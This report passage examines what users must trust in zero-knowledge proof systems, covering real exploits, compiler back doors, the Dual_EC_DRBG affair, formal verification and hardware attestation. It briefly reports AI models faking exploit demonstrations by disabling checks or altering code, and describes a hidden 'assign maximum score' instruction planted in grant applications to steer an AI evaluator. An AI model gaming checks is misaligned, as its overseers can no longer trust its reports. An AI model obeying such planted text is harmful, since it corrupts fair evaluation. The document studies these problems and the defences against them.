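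Axiom reported the flaw on 5 June, and Starknet's developers repaired it soon afterwards. Users lost nothing, because only an authorised prover could submit proofs and a thief would have had to control or compromise it. Users were therefore still relying on the prover's honesty and security, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The first known thefts

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two cases from February 2026, one of them a theft. Veil was a service that let people deposit 0.1 ether and withdraw it anonymously, and Foom was a lottery. Both used Groth16, whose trusted setup has a general phase and a second phase for the particular circuit. The developers of both projects deployed verifiers without anyone contributing a secret to the second phase.

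With the encoded values written as ordinary numbers, a Groth16 verifier checks that

*A* × *B* = *α* × *β* + *x* × *γ* + *C* × *δ*.

The prover supplies *A*, *B* and *C*, and *x* represents the public claim. The Greek letters stand for values from the setup, which anyone can read in encoded form. The software initially sets *γ* and *δ* to the same placeholder value, and the second phase is supposed to multiply *δ* by secret random numbers. If nobody contributes, the 1-of-N assumption fails and *γ* and *δ* stay equal. A cheating prover can then copy *α* and *β* as *A* and *B* and set *C* to −*x*, which makes the last two terms cancel, so the verifier accepts any claim.

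An attacker used 29 false withdrawals to empty Veil of 2.9 ether, about $5,000. Other people used the same method to remove about $1.4 million from Foom. zkSecurity, which employs one of them, calls this a rescue to keep the money from thieves. The firm admits that the same thing could have happened to a project it had audited, because clients often don't ask auditors to review the deployment.

On 14 June 2026, a thief took about $2.15 million from Aztec Connect, a private rollup, without forging a proof. BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to a transaction count that the proof didn't cover. When a user made a deposit, the rollup credited it in its own records, and a contract on the main chain was supposed to deduct the same amount from money the user had already paid in. The thief submitted batches containing a dummy transaction followed by a deposit, with a valid proof covering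 both, but set the transaction count the contract read to one. The contract therefore processed the dummy and stopped before reaching the deposit. The thief received credit for deposits in seven assets without paying for them, then withdrew the money in the normal way.

Aztec Labs, which built the rollup, had retired it three years earlier and said it could do nothing about the theft, according to The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown*. Days later, another of its retired contracts lost about $2 million, as Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week* (2026) reported. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* says that this contract still accepted proofs for a circuit that developers had deleted from the source code years before. Nobody could disable Aztec's contracts to protect depositors, but when a researcher found a missing constraint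 in the zkVM RISC Zero, its developers used an emergency stop to disable the affected verifiers, according to HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker*.

The 2024 study might have led people to overlook the sources of these losses. Of its 141 vulnerabilities, only one was a setup error and 13 were in the surrounding application. But a thief needs just a single usable mistake, and copying two numbers from a public contract is easier than finding a subtle gap in a circuit.

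### Finding bugs with AI

Axiom found the Starknet flaw with a system of AI agents that looks for possible vulnerabilities and tests them by trying to forge proofs. The agents worked from a general instruction, and nobody told them where to look. BlockSec (2026) also credits an AI-assisted review with finding the Zcash circuit flaw, which several audits had missed.

zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* gives a more detailed account of what such tools can and can't do. The firm first asked general-purpose models to examine OpenVM, Axiom's zkVM, and repeated the test when newer models came out. The models labelled several findings critical or high, but nobody could have exploited any of them. The firm then ran its own AI auditor, zkao, for more than nine and a half hours, and it found a serious flaw in one of OpenVM's libraries.

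The library checked the kind of pairing equation that Groth16 verifiers rely on. It computed a number *f* from the equation. To save work, it let the prover supply two helper values, *c* and *u*, and tested whether *f* × *u* equalled a certain power of *c*. It should also have required *u* to belong to a restricted set of numbers, which would have taken three simple comparisons. Without them, a dishonest prover could set *c* to 1 and *u* to 1/*f*, and the test would pass for any pairing equation, true or false. As in the division example, the prover could choose one number and solve for another that the developer had forgotten to restrict.

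People still had to sort through zkao's many reports. zkSecurity had hoped to filter out mistaken reports by asking a model to demonstrate each attack, but models often got their demonstrations to work only by disabling a check or altering part of the code. Both accounts come from companies describing the success of their own tools, and zkSecurity sells zkao. They show that AI can find serious flaws in complicated proof software, but not how many it misses.

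Attackers can run the same kind of search. Developers who check every change can fix a new mistake before anyone exploits it, but nobody can fix a contract like Aztec Connect's, even if someone finds the flaw quickly.

### Compilers that hide their own tampering

Reading the verifier's source code doesn't show what the computer runs. An ordinary compiler translates source code into binary instructions, so whoever supplied the compiler could have tampered with the result. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how to do this without leaving any trace in the source. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, gave this lecture when he received the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. His attack has three stages.

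1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting binary as the official compiler, and restores the original source.

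Anyone who now recompiles the clean source gets another tampered compiler, which adds the secret password to the login program. The same trick could make a verifier accept proofs containing a secret value. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that tampering below the compiler would be even harder to detect. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, reports that Thompson later confirmed he had carried out the attack inside his organisation. A colleague apparently noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

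The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for this attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should do the same job as the suspect one, though its binary differs because the second compiler translates code differently. The tester then compiles the same source with the new compiler and, separately, with the suspect one. If the suspect compiler is clean, the two results should be identical. If it contains Thompson's trick and the second compiler doesn't, the results will differ. To escape detection, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways.

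The test works only if the same source and compiler always produce the same file. Many builds don't meet this condition, for instance because they include the time of compilation. Developers of reproducible builds remove such differences so that independent people can compile a program and compare the results. One honest builder can then reveal that a distributed file doesn't match the source, provided that users compare the files. But builders who all use the same tampered compiler will get the same tampered file, so diverse double-compiling is still useful.

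Neither method shows that the source is correct. An exact build of the faulty division circuit would still accept *q* = 2. Some rollup developers therefore accept a result only if two different proof systems agree on it, as Chaliasos and colleagues describe. A bug in one system then isn't enough to allow a theft, but any disagreement may stop the rollup until somebody resolves it.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

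Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that code meets a specification. People or AI models write the proof in a language that a program such as Lean can check line by line. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input, including those that only a cheat would choose. For instance, a developer could prove that the corrected division circuit accepts only the true quotient and remainder for any number of employees within its range. But if the specification requires only that 5*q* + *r* equal the number of employees, the faulty circuit meets it too.

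In October 2025, the company Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified the circuits for 62 processor instructions in Succinct's zkVM against the official specification. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines that zkVM and lists what users still have to trust, including the core of Lean that checks proofs, the specification, the software that translates the circuit into Lean, and the exact wording and assumptions of every theorem.

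Gunton found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. Three of the other 11 had no theorem. Six that load data from memory had unfinished proofs, and for four of those the developers had also written the wrong specification, which compared instructions that load two or four bytes with one that loads a single byte. Because of a copying error, another theorem assumed that one value was both 0 and 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a proof that established nothing about the circuit, although the circuit turned out to be correct.

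The theorem for the remaining instruction, a jump to another part of the program, excluded some valid inputs, and the zkVM failed on those inputs. Its developers had omitted a step from the jump, so the zkVM couldn't prove certain correct programs. A standard set of processor tests exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it. Even for the 51 instructions, each theorem covers only a single step. The announcement acknowledged that the proofs assumed the steps fitted together correctly and that memory stayed consistent between them.

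Succinct also used formal verification to check VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to proof systems based on hash functions. The designers had written about thirty pages of mathematics that no outside expert had reviewed. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Anthropic's Claude models to express the main theorems in Lean and prove them. This took the staff one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalising a proof by hand often takes experts ten times as long as writing it.

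The work exposed an error in the designers' claim that one protocol had perfect zero knowledge, meaning that it leaks nothing. The protocol has only statistical zero knowledge, which allows a negligible leak. Dalal says the difference doesn't matter in practice. The models wrote the proofs largely by themselves, and Lean rejected any that were wrong.

Lean couldn't check whether the definitions matched what the designers meant, so people had to read those themselves, and a full protocol can require about a thousand lines. The models repeatedly reversed the order of logical conditions, like changing "every lock has a key" to "one key opens every lock". They also defined a cheating prover with less information than a real one would have. A theorem based on that definition could be correct and still leave users exposed to an ordinary cheat. Dalal advises writing the definitions by hand and leaving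 only the proofs to the model.

The result supports the theorems in the paper, not the software that runs VEIL. The programmers of that software still have to put the right values into the hash.

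## Standards bodies and the constants they publish

Programmers who implement a proof system seldom choose its hash function, elliptic curve or source of random numbers themselves. Reading the research in order to decide takes so long that most rely on standards organisations, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen observe in *Dual EC* (2015). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes its standards free. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a non-profit body, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes, charge for theirs.

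US federal agencies generally have to protect sensitive data with products that a laboratory has tested against NIST's standards. Suppliers who want government customers therefore implement what NIST has approved, and they often sell the same product to everyone else. Programmers who never change a software library's default setting use whichever algorithm the library selects. People who use the finished program don't see these choices, and a committee's mistake can reach them through many products at once. This happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006 and whose design allowed for a back door.

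### How the back door works

A computer collects a little physical randomness and uses a generator to stretch it into many random-looking numbers. The generator holds a secret number called its state, and anyone who learns the state can compute the numbers that follow. In a zero-knowledge proof, anyone who could predict the prover's random numbers could work out the prover's secret from the prover's answers, even if the proof system were sound.

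Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published constants, the points *P* and *Q* on an elliptic curve. Adding *Q* to itself *s* times gives another point, *sQ*. Computing *sQ* is easy, but finding *s* from *sQ* is a discrete logarithm problem.

1. A generator in state *s* computes *sQ* and outputs its x-coordinate without the first 16 bits.
2. It computes *sP*, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the new state.

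Some number *d* always satisfies *P* = *dQ*. Finding *d* from the two points is infeasible on ordinary computers, but whoever creates the points can choose *d* first. That person needs only one full output to find the next state. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, use the curve's equation to recover the point *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*. This gives the next state because *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*.

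The same trick works with powers modulo 23. Here *Q* is 2 and *P* is 8, and the generator raises them to the power *s* instead of adding them *s* times. In state 4, it outputs 2^4 = 16, and its next state is the remainder of 8^4, which is 2. Someone who knows that 8 is 2^3 can find that state by cubing the output, since 16^3 also leaves a remainder of 2. They can then predict the next two outputs, 4 and 13.

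*P* and *Q* are therefore like the parameters of a trusted setup with a single participant. Users were safe only if that participant had not kept *d*, which they could not check.

An attacker also needs to see some of the generator's output. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, sends some random numbers openly and uses others to make secret keys. Bernstein and colleagues tested the attack in 2014 with a larger team. They did not know the real *d*, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with their own. With 16 processors, they needed at most three seconds to break a connection that used one version of BSAFE, a library from the company RSA Security, and about an hour for another version. Microsoft's library took up to three hours. The fourth, a version of OpenSSL, had a bug that made its self-test fail whenever anyone selected Dual_EC_DRBG, so they had to fix the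 bug first. That version had nevertheless passed the laboratory tests for NIST's standards.

### From a committee to a default setting

Dual_EC_DRBG came out of an ANSI committee that was writing a standard for banks. John Kelsey, who took part for NIST, recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the work became mainly a US government effort after a slow start. Staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, also took part. The NSA supplied the generator, including the constants *P* and *Q*.

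ISO was writing its own standard, which didn't include Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included the generator. ISO published a standard with the generator in 2005.

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker would need. Johnson added that somebody could instead generate *Q* in a standard public way, "but NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he hadn't understood why this mattered.

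Two Certicom employees had discovered the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the ANSI committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST compromised by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to. The standard also barred anyone who did so from certification, which suppliers needed to keep their government customers. According to Kelsey, nobody seems to have used the option.

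In early 2006, outside cryptographers showed that the output of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG was measurably biased, which was reason enough to reject it. NIST still included it in the standard it published that June. The standard's two listed authors worked for NIST, and the NSA's contributors appeared only in the acknowledgements.

NIST's March 2007 revision made the attack easier. The 2006 version let programs mix in extra data, such as the time, before each request, which often broke the link between an output and the next state. The revision restored the link by adding another update of the state after each request. The official purpose was to protect past outputs if somebody stole the current state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this without helping an attacker.

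Dan Shumow and Ferguson publicly warned of the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* noted that the standard gave no derivation of *Q*. In November, Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness could only be described as a back door. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the generator.

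Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. In September 2013, the *New York Times* and other newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about a programme to weaken cryptographic standards. NIST's list of tested products turned out to include dozens of libraries that offered the generator, and RSA Security's BSAFE library used it by default. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that NIST told people to stop using it and that RSA Security warned customers against its own default. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default. NIST announced in April 2014 that it would remove the generator from the standard, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*.

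### What is established about the NSA

NIST staff confirm that the NSA supplied the generator and its points. Johnson's email shows that the agency resisted a public derivation of the points. Mathematically, whoever created them could have known *d*, and the experiments show that *d* would have been enough to read encrypted connections.

The claims that the NSA kept *d* and that it used *d* are both inferences. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, still called this an allegation.

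Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and didn't mind if others used different points. He also said that nobody had shown that the attack worked in real life, though the team that included Bernstein had published its experiments a month earlier. His account explains why the NSA's points were in the standard, but not why Johnson could not discuss a public derivation or why the agency would pay a company to make the generator its customers' default. The inference that the NSA meant to create a back door is therefore strong, even without a document that contains *d*.

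Users were exposed whatever the NSA intended. If it kept *d*, they also depended on its staff not leaking the number and on nobody stealing it from the agency's computers. An eavesdropper who used *d* would have left no trace in the connection.

### How NIST explained its failure

NIST asked an advisory committee to review its procedures, and the committee consulted seven outside experts. They included the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, but also a senior executive of ANSI, which had standardised the same generator.

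Kelsey gives four reasons for the failure. NIST lacked knowledge of elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The editors ignored or played down outside criticism, a member of the ANSI committee championed the generator, and poor records made it hard to reconstruct decisions. In a draft passage on the generator's security, Kelsey had written that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys".

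In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more experts, hold open competitions where appropriate, and be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST committed to naming all co-authors and answering every comment publicly. Kelsey thought such changes were mostly not enough to prevent another case, and put more hope in independent expertise and a different culture at NIST. Naming the NSA as an author helps readers decide what to examine more closely, but someone still needs the expertise to judge what they find.

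### Constants that anyone can derive

NIST could have removed the suspicion over *Q* by hashing a published phrase and converting the result into a point on the curve. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation, and even the person who chose the phrase would have had to solve a discrete logarithm to find *d*. Cryptographers call such values "nothing up my sleeve" numbers.

Some zero-knowledge systems need the same precaution. A common commitment to a number *m* is the point *mG* + *rH*, where *r* is random and *G* and *H* are published points. Suppose a prover secretly knows that *H* = 3*G*. A commitment to 5 with *r* = 2 and a commitment to 2 with *r* = 3 are then both 11*G*, so the prover can open 11*G* as either number. Choosing *H* by hashing prevents this as long as discrete logarithms remain hard to compute.

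A public derivation gives less protection when the danger is a weak curve instead of a hidden relation between points. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses an attacker who knows of a weakness that the public doesn't, generates curves until one has it, and publishes only that curve's derivation. The attack's feasibility depends on how many derivations the public would accept as natural. If one curve in a million were weak, the attacker would need about a million plausible derivations. Combining fifty famous constants, ten hash functions, twenty ways of writing a number and a hundred small variations in the procedure would give that many.

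NIST's widely used P-256 curve comes from hashing a long seed that its creators never explained. Kelsey said in 2015 that nobody knew of a significant attack on NIST's curves when programmers implemented them as specified. That is reassuring about known weaknesses, but it can't rule out a secret one, which someone could have introduced by trying seeds until one produced a weak curve. Fixing the derivation procedure before anyone computes a curve leaves much less room for such a search.

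### Competitions and international votes

In an open competition, designers submit complete systems and rival teams try to break them. NIST used this method to choose cryptography that should resist quantum computers. Regenscheid (2025), in *Update on the NIST standardization of Additional Signature Schemes*, reports that NIST received 82 submissions in 2017, advanced 69 to the first round and 26 to the second, and published its final standards in 2024. An agency could still submit a design with a hidden flaw, but rival teams would have a reason to look for it.

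The public still has to trust that reviewers looked in the right places and reported what they found, and that NIST chose well among the remaining candidates. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had passed three rounds, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not standardised SIKE, so the competition worked, but nobody had noticed the weakness in five years of scrutiny.

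A vote by many countries reduces the trust required only if several of them have experts who examine the design themselves. ISO's members had approved a draft without Dual_EC_DRBG but ended up with a standard that included it. ANSI, NIST and ISO all published the same generator with the same points from the same source, so their approvals were not independent checks. Charging for documents also keeps potential reviewers away.

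### Zero-knowledge standards in 2026

NIST has no standard for general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs. In January 2026 it began collecting candidates through a call that mainly concerns splitting secret keys among several parties. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) explains that the result will be reference material for future recommendations. Teams that propose a zero-knowledge proof must supply a specification, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. They must also state what kind of soundness the proof has and demonstrate the proof on a related task, such as proving knowledge of a private key.

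By October NIST listed five teams with zero-knowledge entries:

- Schmivitz, eight people, with proofs that use a technique called VOLE-in-the-head
- SmallWood, two people, with proofs that rely on hash functions
- LaZer, four people, with proofs that rely on lattices, a kind of mathematics thought to resist quantum computers
- Zama, thirteen people, with a system called ZHEnith as part of a larger entry on computing with encrypted data
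- ark-pq, four people, with a system of the same name

Groth16, PLONK and Halo 2, which blockchains already use, are not on the list. The organisers originally planned to receive full submissions in October 2026 (Brandao, 2026, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*), but NIST has put off confirming the deadlines until after the last preview talks.

NIST may standardise a narrower zero-knowledge proof sooner. In 2026 it moved nine candidates in its competition for additional digital signatures to a third round, after 18 months of public analysis, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*. Three of them, FAEST, MQOM and SDitH, use zero-knowledge techniques, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process*. In these schemes, the signer in effect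 proves knowledge of a private key. This is one fixed statement, whereas a general proof system has to handle any circuit a developer writes.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a sister organisation for research. There, Michele Orrù of the French research agency CNRS and Cathie Yun of Apple are drafting two documents that address some of the mistakes programmers make. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) calls the transform "notoriously easy" to get wrong. It specifies how to hash the statement and every message from the prover, and includes test cases that a verifier should reject. A programmer who followed the draft would avoid the kind of omission that OtterSec found in six proof systems. But the draft still assumes that the hash function behaves as a random oracle.

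Their other draft, *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (2026), covers simple statements about points on two elliptic curves, one of them P-256. These are enough to prove, for example, that a committed number lies within a range. Whoever writes the statement is still responsible for choosing the right equations. According to *Crypto Forum (cfrg) Internet Drafts*, the same research group is working on BBS signatures, which let people prove that they hold a signed credential while revealing only part of it. Orrù and Yun intend both their drafts to be informational, so they would not be IETF standards even when finished.

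Both drafts replaced earlier versions that carried the name of ZKProof, an open initiative in which academics and companies write reference material. NIST collaborated with ZKProof from 2019 to 2024. ISO has long had a standard for proving identity with zero-knowledge techniques, ISO/IEC 9798-5, and its project 27565 covers guidance on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect privacy. Neither specifies how to build a general-purpose proof system.

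NIST's call and the IETF-related drafts also give developers no standard way to translate programs into circuits, run a trusted setup or build a zkVM. A laboratory can certify the hash function inside a STARK against NIST's standards, but NIST has no standard for the STARK itself. A regulator who wants to accept proofs therefore has to pick a proof system or let the prover pick one, and either way rely on its designers and auditors. A good standard would spare the regulator that decision, but any flaw in it would affect everyone who followed it.

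## Hardware makers and attestation

Instead of choosing a proof system, a regulator could ask for a signed statement from the processor that did the calculation. Some processors can set aside a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that other software can't reach. It can also sign a report, called an attestation, of the code loaded there. An attestation is evidence only for someone who trusts the processor's manufacturer.

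Makers developed the server versions mainly for cloud computing. A company that rents a virtual machine normally exposes its data to the hypervisor, the cloud operator's software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design from the chip maker AMD that treats the hypervisor as an attacker. The hypervisor can still stop a customer's program, but the hardware should prevent it from reading the program's memory or changing it unnoticed.

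### From the maker's root key to a signed report

AMD's chain of signatures works as follows.

1. AMD keeps a root key in secure hardware and uses it to sign another key for each family of processors.
2. During manufacture, AMD fuses secrets into each chip. The chip derives its own signing key from these secrets and its firmware version, and AMD certifies that key with the family key.
3. When a virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the chip measures the code. It hashes each page of memory together with the page's address and the previous hash. The final hash is the measurement, and it changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the pages in a different order.
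4. The running program requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own. The security processor adds the measurement and the firmware version, then signs the report with the chip's key.
5. The remote checker traces the chip's certificate back to AMD's root key, makes sure that AMD hasn't revoked it, and verifies the signature. The checker then compares the measurement with the one expected for the approved program.

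The 64 bytes link the report to a particular session. If the checker sends a fresh random number and finds it in the report, the report is not a replay of an old one. The program can also include a hash of its encryption key, which shows that the connection ends inside the protected area.

The measurement identifies the code loaded at the start, but not anything the program fetches later. An accurate measurement also doesn't show that the code is free of back doors.

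### What each party must do right

The maker must keep its root keys secret, build chips without back doors and write firmware that attackers can't exploit. Asad and colleagues say that the design "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". That trust has already failed once, on the first generation of these chips, when researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the seed behind a chip's signing keys. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, so even a checker who insisted on the latest version would have accepted the forgeries.

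The design assumes that the cloud operator's hypervisor may be hostile but relies on the operator to keep intruders away from the running machines. Operators often also supply the firmware that starts the virtual machine. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual explains in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Google signs and publishes its firmware but not the source code, and that outsiders can't reproduce the build. A customer can therefore confirm that the machine started with Google's firmware without knowing what that firmware does.

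Somebody must also publish the reference measurements, the list of hashes that checkers should accept. If the publisher adds the hash of a doctored program, the processor will sign an accurate report about that program and every checker will approve it. Reproducible builds help outsiders catch this, but only if the publisher releases the source code. The publisher also has to remove the hashes of versions that turn out to be faulty.

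### Safety tests inside a protected area

Attestation is the main rival to zero-knowledge proofs for AI because the processor runs the model in the ordinary way instead of proving each step. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without protection. A preprint cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that proving a single token from a model of that size took 150 seconds on one core, although one company now claims far faster proving.

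The prototype was still slow and expensive, mostly because it ran on ordinary processors. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for running AI models, produced 202 tokens per second. The researchers put the extra cost over a GPU at 21.7 times, but in their price table that ratio is for an unprotected processor, and the ratio for the enclave is about 48. They expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support protected computing.

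The proposal addresses cases where a developer won't hand over a model's weights and an auditor won't reveal the test questions, since the developer could train the model on them.

1. If the model is too large, a protected environment compresses it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation of a fresh environment. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
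3. The environment runs the tests and publishes the score in a public log, with a signature that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
4. When the developer later offers the model to users from such an environment, each reply can carry a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

The compression statement proves where the smaller model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 58.9 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the models could take in. A gap of that size could decide whether a model passes a safety test.

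Amazon designed the enclaves, signs their attestations and owns the buildings, so the prototype relies on one company in all three roles. Schnabl and colleagues count memory encryption among the protections against physical attack. The Ritual engineer disputes this, writing that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on different makers' hardware. This makes a score harder to forge but a leak more likely. Suppose three makers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of failing. If a checker requires all three results to agree, a score can be forged only if all three makers fail, and the chance of that is 0.8 per cent. But any one failure can leak the model or the questions, and the chance of at least one failure is 49 per cent.

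### Grant applications that contain hidden instructions

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) adapts the idea to public funding agencies. An agency may want to hide its model and scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, but rejected applicants need a way to check that the agency followed its declared procedure.

For each application, the environment would sign an "attested evaluation bundle". The bundle would contain the model's evaluation, a timestamp, the measurement of the model and rubric, and hashes of the submitted file, the cleaned text, the full input to the model and the output. An appeal board could use it to confirm that the agency evaluated the right file with the approved model and didn't edit the score afterwards.

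The auditor chooses the inputs in an attestable audit, but in Bicakci's system they come from people who want a high score. An applicant might hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page. Bicakci therefore adds software that removes invisible content and records anything that looks suspicious. This software runs outside the protected environment, but an auditor can rerun it on the original file and compare the hashes.

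The agency would publish a list of approved measurements in advance, so it couldn't change which rubric counts as correct after a complaint. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the list, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it. Even then, an attestation can't show that the rubric is fair. Bicakci reports no prototype.

The agency could also evaluate an application several times and keep the score it liked. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the same compressed model scored between 48.6 and 52.6 per cent on MMLU across three set-ups, a difference they attributed to random sampling. A public log exposes repeated runs only if every run reaches it, and the agency could block some because it controls the network connection. Fixing the model's random choices in the approved configuration would remove most of the agency's freedom to choose between scores.

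### Attacks with cheap equipment

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on processors that encrypt their memory. All of them required physical access to the server.

According to KU Leuven, its researchers carried out the Battering RAM attack with a home-made device costing less than 50 euros. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand electronics worth less than $1,000 to extract an attestation key from Intel's older protected environment (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to current Intel and AMD servers on a similar budget, and extracted attestation keys from machines that counted as fully up to date. Nvidia's protected GPUs depend on these processors, so the attack also undermined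 the GPUs' attestations.

An attacker who has extracted such a key can sign a report stating that approved code is running in a protected environment when it isn't. The signature is genuine, so a remote check doesn't detect the false report. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and receive its secret key material. Attestation keys are most at risk on Intel's processors because these processors handle the keys in main memory, where the attacks can reach them.

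Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks. Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for the first two attacks, and kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies had published these limits beforehand, and their reply is reasonable for a customer whose data is in a well-guarded cloud data centre.

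Hardware makers' assurances cover a customer who distrusts the cloud operator's software. They are much less reassuring for a regulator inspecting an AI developer that owns its servers, because the regulator has to consider that the owner may be the attacker. The developer has unlimited physical access to the machines and employs the guards. The TEE.fail attack also requires control of the operating system, according to the account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), but the developer already has that control.

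### Repairs that rely on guards

No complete fix was available by September 2026. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to how the processors encrypt memory. Makers can change this only in new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that. Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors, which adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

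AMD has fixed other flaws, including one that required physical access and fell outside its stated threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates for that flaw from December 2025. A maker can therefore choose to defend against some physical attacks, at least when new firmware is enough.

The main response has been to check who controls the machine, which an ordinary attestation can't establish. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), who work for Intel, acknowledge this in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. Their draft sets out a format in which an organisation signs a statement that a particular chip belongs to a named owner, so that a checker can reject a valid report from an unknown machine. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, says the company has released a first tool for extracting the chips' identifiers. Sakurai,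 who works for a company in this field, proposes a similar scheme that covers several makers' chips and adds about five milliseconds to a check.

These endorsements add another trusted party, the organisation that guards the building. They can also go out of date. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. If the owner sells a server after one year, its endorsement could mislead checkers for another four years unless someone withdraws it.

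An endorsement that an AI developer signs for its own servers would confirm only that the party under inspection has them. A regulator would need someone else to keep the servers in their building, or inspectors to seal and visit them. Either arrangement gives up some of the remote checking that made attestation attractive.

### Facts that a device has to measure

A verifier doesn't have to trust the machine that made a zero-knowledge proof, but the developer depends on that machine to keep the witness, such as a model's weights, secret. A developer that rents servers to make its proofs may expose the weights to the cloud operator unless it uses a trusted execution environment.

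Verifiers need to trust hardware again when a rule concerns the physical world. Suppose a rule limits a data centre to 1,000 units of computing a month. The developer can prove that the calculations for one training run add up to 600 units, but no proof about that run can show that the site did nothing else, so verifiers have to rely on meters installed at the site.

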